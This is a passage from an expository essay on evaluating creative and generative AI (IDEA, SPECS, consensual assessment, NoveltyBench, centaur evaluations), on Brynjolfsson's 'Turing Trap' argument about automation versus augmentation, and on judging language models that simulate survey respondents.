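If the strange piece takes an effort of 0.8 and the pastiche 0.1, the strange piece scores 0.65 as an acquired taste and 0.35 for instant appeal. The pastiche scores 0.35 as an acquired taste and 0.75 for instant appeal.

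Pease and Colton argue that a work has had some impact if any of these combined scores approaches 1, but a work with no impact can also score fairly high. If a piece leaves everyone exactly as they were and takes no effort, its popularity is 0.5, and so is its "disgust", which the formulas make equal to 1 minus popularity. It therefore scores 0.75 for instant appeal, as much as the pastiche, and 0.75 for "shock", which has the same formula with disgust in place of popularity. Its indifference score of 1 shows that it had no impact, so researchers should check that score before trusting the others.

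An artist could get a high divisiveness score by insulting half the audience, and a high popularity score by inviting only fans. Pease and Colton avoid the question of who should be in the audience by assuming an ideal one with ideal background knowledge, but experimenters can't recruit such an audience. IDEA has had very little use. The computer scientist Anna Jordanous called it "to-date, unused" in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?*, a 2022 paper on whether the field should compete for state-of-the-art scores. Lamb and colleagues do mention one trial, from 2015, in which non-experts applied IDEA and two other models. The criteria were not independent of one another, which is unsurprising for IDEA because its disgust score is 1 minus its popularity score.

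### Choosing a definition first

In Jordanous's own method, SPECS, researchers state what they mean by creativity, turn that definition into standards, and test the program against them. Jordanous recommends basing the definition on 14 components taken from an analysis of how people write about creativity. They include originality, value, competence in the field, social interaction, and the ability to evaluate one's own work. The result is usually a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which a developer can use to decide what to work on.

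*The longer term value of creativity judgements in computational creativity* (Jordanous, 2016) looks back at a trial from a 2011 conference. Two judges watched seven-minute talks about five programs, rated each program from 0 to 10 on the 14 components, and said which components mattered most for that kind of work. They also ranked the programs by how creative each seemed overall. Jordanous then reused the ratings for another method, the "creative tripod", which requires a program to show skill, imagination and appreciation. The table gives the rankings and how often other researchers had cited each program's paper five years later.

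| Program | SPECS | Judges' opinion | Creative tripod | Citations by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARCI (chooses images for adjectives) | 1 | 2 | 2= | 5 |
| Story generator | 2 | 3 | 2= | 3 |
| Poetry generator | 3= | 4= | 1 | 8 |
| Soundtrack generator | 3= | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Collage generator | 5 | 4= | 5 | 3 |

The methods agree fairly well that the collage generator was weak and DARCI strong, but they disagree about the rest. The judges placed the poetry generator joint last, yet other researchers cited it most. Citations show how useful a paper was to researchers rather than how creative the program was. Five programs are also too few to show which method predicts anything.

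The SPECS ranking depended partly on what each speaker mentioned in the talk. For each important component, a program got two points for a high rating, one for a middling rating, and none for a low or missing one. A component the speaker forgot to mention therefore scored the same as one the program did badly. The collage generator received few ratings on some qualities, so it may have ranked last partly because its seven-minute talk left out relevant information.

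In an earlier comparison, *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, Jordanous (2014) asked developers of music improvisation programs to judge the evaluation methods themselves. Two of them ranked five methods. Al Biles put SPECS first, the creative tripod second and FACE last. Bob Keller put Graeme Ritchie's criteria first, SPECS second and the tripod last. Ritchie's criteria test whether a program's output is typical of its genre and valuable. Jordanous sensibly hid the names of the methods, since SPECS is Jordanous's own. Still, two rankings are very little evidence, and Biles had written one of the programs under evaluation.

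The same comparison gives a better reason to define creativity first. Some people were asked how creative the programs were without being given a definition. Several asked for one, and some admitted that they had rated how good the music was.

The freedom to choose a definition also lets a researcher cheat. Lamb and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Dan Ventura about an imaginary program called RASTER, which generates random pixels and keeps the result if a similar picture exists online. A generous researcher could say that RASTER satisfies the creative tripod because it shows imagination by searching at random, appreciation by checking its results, and skill by making images. SPECS requires researchers to write down their definition, which makes a definition like this visible but doesn't forbid it. Jordanous strongly encourages researchers to use outside judges, which would make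 this kind of cheating harder.

### Panels of experts

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 approach left creativity undefined. In her consensual assessment technique, as Lamb and colleagues explain it, people with similar experience each make something, such as a collage. Experts in the field then rate how creative each collage is, working separately, without criteria, and using the whole scale. The researcher can treat the ratings as a measure of creativity if they agree closely; otherwise the assessment has failed. Psychologists have used the technique widely on people, and judges with enough expertise tend to agree.

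A program can get high marks from a panel even when everyone recognizes its work as a computer's. But the researcher still has to choose between naming the author, which may prejudice the panel, and withholding framing information.

Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that they are right, because they may have learned the same taste, as the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment may have. A panel's verdict applies only to its own field. People's scores in one field barely predict their scores in another, and the psychologist John Baer concludes that there is no general creative ability to measure. A program that impresses a panel of poets may therefore be a poor composer.

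A developer can't afford to consult ten poets after every training step, which partly protects the panel from gaming. The obvious shortcut is to train a second program to predict the panel's ratings. The first program would then learn to produce work that the predictor rates highly, much as a GAN's generator learns to produce output that its discriminator classifies as real, and it could exploit any mistakes in the predictor.

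Lamb and colleagues suggest that researchers can also send a program's work to the galleries, journals or customers that judge human work. This is a fair test of whether people want the work, as long as the customers are real people rather than bots like those that stream AI tracks on Deezer.

### Originality and variety

A panel that rates one work at a time can miss that a program keeps producing the same thing. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test music generators and separates three meanings of originality: not copying the training data, producing varied output, and being creative. Researchers can measure the first two without defining creativity.

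Evaluators can search a music program's training data for close matches to its output, which catches outright copying that a listening test can miss. Deciding what counts as a match is harder when the program changes the key or borrows only part of a melody.

Lerch and colleagues' standard for variety is that a program's output should be as diverse as its training data. Researchers have to check several properties separately, since a program might use many different instruments but always write the same tune. Lerch and colleagues also cite research by Liu and Jin that found a trade-off between variety and quality in modern audio generators.

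NoveltyBench (2025) measures variety in language models' answers. It gives a model the same open-ended request ten times, and a trained classifier groups the answers that are essentially alike. The number of groups is the score. A model that tells one joke six times, another three times and a third once scores 3 out of 10, even if all three jokes would pass as human. NoveltyBench tested 20 models and found that the leading ones were less varied than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Newer models may do better.

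A system can score high on variety by producing nonsense. Lamb and colleagues describe a study in which people found random statements more surprising than statements by humans or computers, but worse in every other way. NoveltyBench addresses this with a second score, which credits only answers that differ from earlier ones and also rates their quality. Kevin Burns's experiments with people support combining the two. He multiplied ratings of how surprising a work was by ratings of how meaningful it was, so a surprising work with no meaning would score zero. The product accounted for 70% of the variation in ratings of creativity.

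NoveltyBench uses a classifier to determine whether answers are different, so a model trained on its score could still learn to make whichever small changes get an answer classified as new.

Jordanous accepts that any measure will have such faults. The 2022 paper suggests a yearly competition in which researchers set shared tasks, use measures that are "good enough", and replace them as their faults become clear. It warns about Goodhart's law. It also notes that people outside computational creativity have hardly adopted the field's methods, so nobody has seen how well they would hold up under pressure from a large company.

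### The Turing Trap

When a machine does ordinary work, people can usually tell whether it did the job. For this kind of work, the objection to copying humans is economic. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that AI which replicates what workers do makes them replaceable, so they lose bargaining power over their wages and eventually their political influence. AI that lets people do new things keeps them indispensable. A fully automated society could in principle share its wealth, but people whose work nobody needed would be trapped, because they would have no power to insist on a share.

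Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks researchers, businesses and policymakers are all drawn toward the trap. An existing human skill is a convenient goal for researchers because people have already shown that the task is possible. Automating one task is simpler for a manager than reorganizing the business, and the savings are easy to measure.

Brynjolfsson also argues that copying people creates less value than doing new things. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had cheap pots and no need to work, but no modern medicine. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers in bookshops. Instead, Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

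Historically, technology has often made workers more valuable. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, and when jet engines allowed each pilot to carry more passengers farther, demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Brynjolfsson warns that this pattern may not continue. The essay also reports that among 950 occupations, there were none in which machine learning could do every task, but that count predates today's language models and is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

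In this argument, "human-like" means able to do a person's job, whereas in a Turing test it means able to pass for a person. A robot cashier that nobody would mistake for a person can still replace one, and a chatbot that plays a convincing introvert may be no use to an employer. But in jobs where customers care who they are dealing with, replacing a person can depend on passing for one. In Luo and colleagues' sales calls, for example, the chatbot was a good substitute for a person only when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot.

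### Gonçalves's reply

Gonçalves objects that the line between automation and augmentation is "conceptually vague, empirically undertested", and that economic history gives it little support. A nineteenth-century knitting frame could be said to have augmented its operator, who could make far more cloth than a hand worker, but it also took away other people's livelihoods. Amazon is a poor example of augmentation, in Gonçalves's view, because its subcontracted workers have little bargaining power, and it isn't clear whether its warehouse machines augment the people or the reverse.

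The objection is right that one can't always classify a machine by looking at it. Suppose ten translators each translate ten pages a day, and a new tool doubles their speed. If customers still want 100 pages a day, five translators can do the work and the other five lose their jobs. If lower prices raise demand to 300 pages, the agency needs fifteen translators. Whether the tool eliminates or creates jobs therefore depends on demand. The pilots in Brynjolfsson's example kept their jobs because lower prices raised demand.

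Gonçalves also denies that Turing is to blame, arguing that modern societies had strong incentives to automate long before 1950 and that a better question is why their economies concentrate the gains. Gonçalves asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automating manual work.

Brynjolfsson largely agrees about the incentives, since much of the essay is about why managers and investors prefer to cut labor costs. The remaining disagreement is about how much the goals of AI researchers matter. If companies will automate whatever saves money, a new benchmark won't stop them, but it can affect which tools they can buy. Neither author measures that effect.

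### Scoring a person and an AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose that researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They expect this to turn development away from replacing people, and to measure qualities, such as helpfulness, that a test without people can't measure directly.

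The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out what such an evaluation needs. The researcher specifies who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Performance is then a function of two resources:

Y = f(K, L),

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Researchers report the score for the person alone, f(0, L), for the AI alone, f(K, 0), and for the two together. They also report how much another minute of human time or another unit of computing would add.

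An invented example shows how this can change the ranking of two models. The scores are out of 100, and both models get an hour of human time and the same computing budget.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 82 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank Model A first, but people work badly with it, perhaps because they can't tell when it is wrong and overrule its good answers. Model B makes more mistakes on its own, but if it shows its reasoning, a person can catch them. This can happen with real systems. Bansal and colleagues found that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites their work in support of a similar proposal.

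However, a centaur score doesn't necessarily favor augmentation. Suppose Model C scores 90 alone, and the person just submits its answers. The team also scores 90 and beats Model B's team, although the person has contributed nothing. The full report would show that another minute of human time adds nothing to the score, but a manager could read that as a reason to dismiss the person.

Developers could also inflate the reported gain from human involvement by making the AI worse on its own or by recruiting unusually skilled people. Researchers can prevent the first by ranking teams on their final score, and the second by assigning people to models at random.

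Haupt told the lab that the idea grew out of companies' long history of running randomized trials, so the basic method is well tested, though not as a standard for AI benchmarks. The lab says such evaluations are rare because they are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and because machine learning teams lack experience with human studies. It was still preparing its own evaluations when it described the project. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* treats these difficulties as surmountable.

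Researchers also have to decide what makes a good partnership between people and AI. *UpBench* (2025), which describes a benchmark based on real jobs, mentions a study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving feedback to a system could reduce people's trust in it even when its accuracy improved. A system could therefore score higher on its finished work but lower on user trust.

Creative software has been evaluated this way for longer. In the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire that Carroll and Latulipe published in 2009, people rate how well a tool supports their own creative work. Lamb and colleagues knew of no other model whose validity had been tested the way psychologists test their measures. The index can't evaluate a program that works alone, but it measures what matters to the many people who use a music or image generator for help with their own work.

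### When imitation is the purpose

Lamb and colleagues reject Turing-style tests for creative programs, except those meant to produce work like a person's. The same exception applies outside art, for example to a patient's restored voice or to the language models some researchers use to simulate people. A simulated respondent that answers better than people do is useless for trying out a survey before paying for real respondents.

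Even then, passing as human is the wrong test, because a survey is about a population. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, 40% of real people answer 1, 20% answer 3 and 40% answer 5. A model that always answers 3 gets the average exactly right, and nobody could call any one of its answers inhuman. But it has turned a bitterly divided public into a contented one. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is

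(0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8,

which is a very poor imitation. A fair test would compare the whole spread of answers, for each group that the survey is about, on questions the model has not seen. The last condition matters because a model could otherwise do well by remembering published polls.

Matching people's answers also doesn't show that a model reaches them as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this argument about Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on the results of psychology experiments and presented as a step toward a general model of the mind. (Centaur is unrelated to centaur evaluations.) The paper argues that researchers should assess a system's internal workings as well as its performance, and that similar behavior alone doesn't justify calling it human-like. A model that gets the right answers by other means may be enough for someone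 who only wants to forecast a survey, but not for someone who wants to know why people answer as they do.

Centaur evaluations may come to depend on good imitations of people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that simulated users could make these evaluations cheaper to design, but that nobody has yet built simulators that researchers widely trust. ML Anthology lists Brynjolfsson as an author of two position papers from 2025, one arguing that AI should not be an imitation game and the other titled *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can want accurate imitations of people for experiments without wanting them to take people's jobs.
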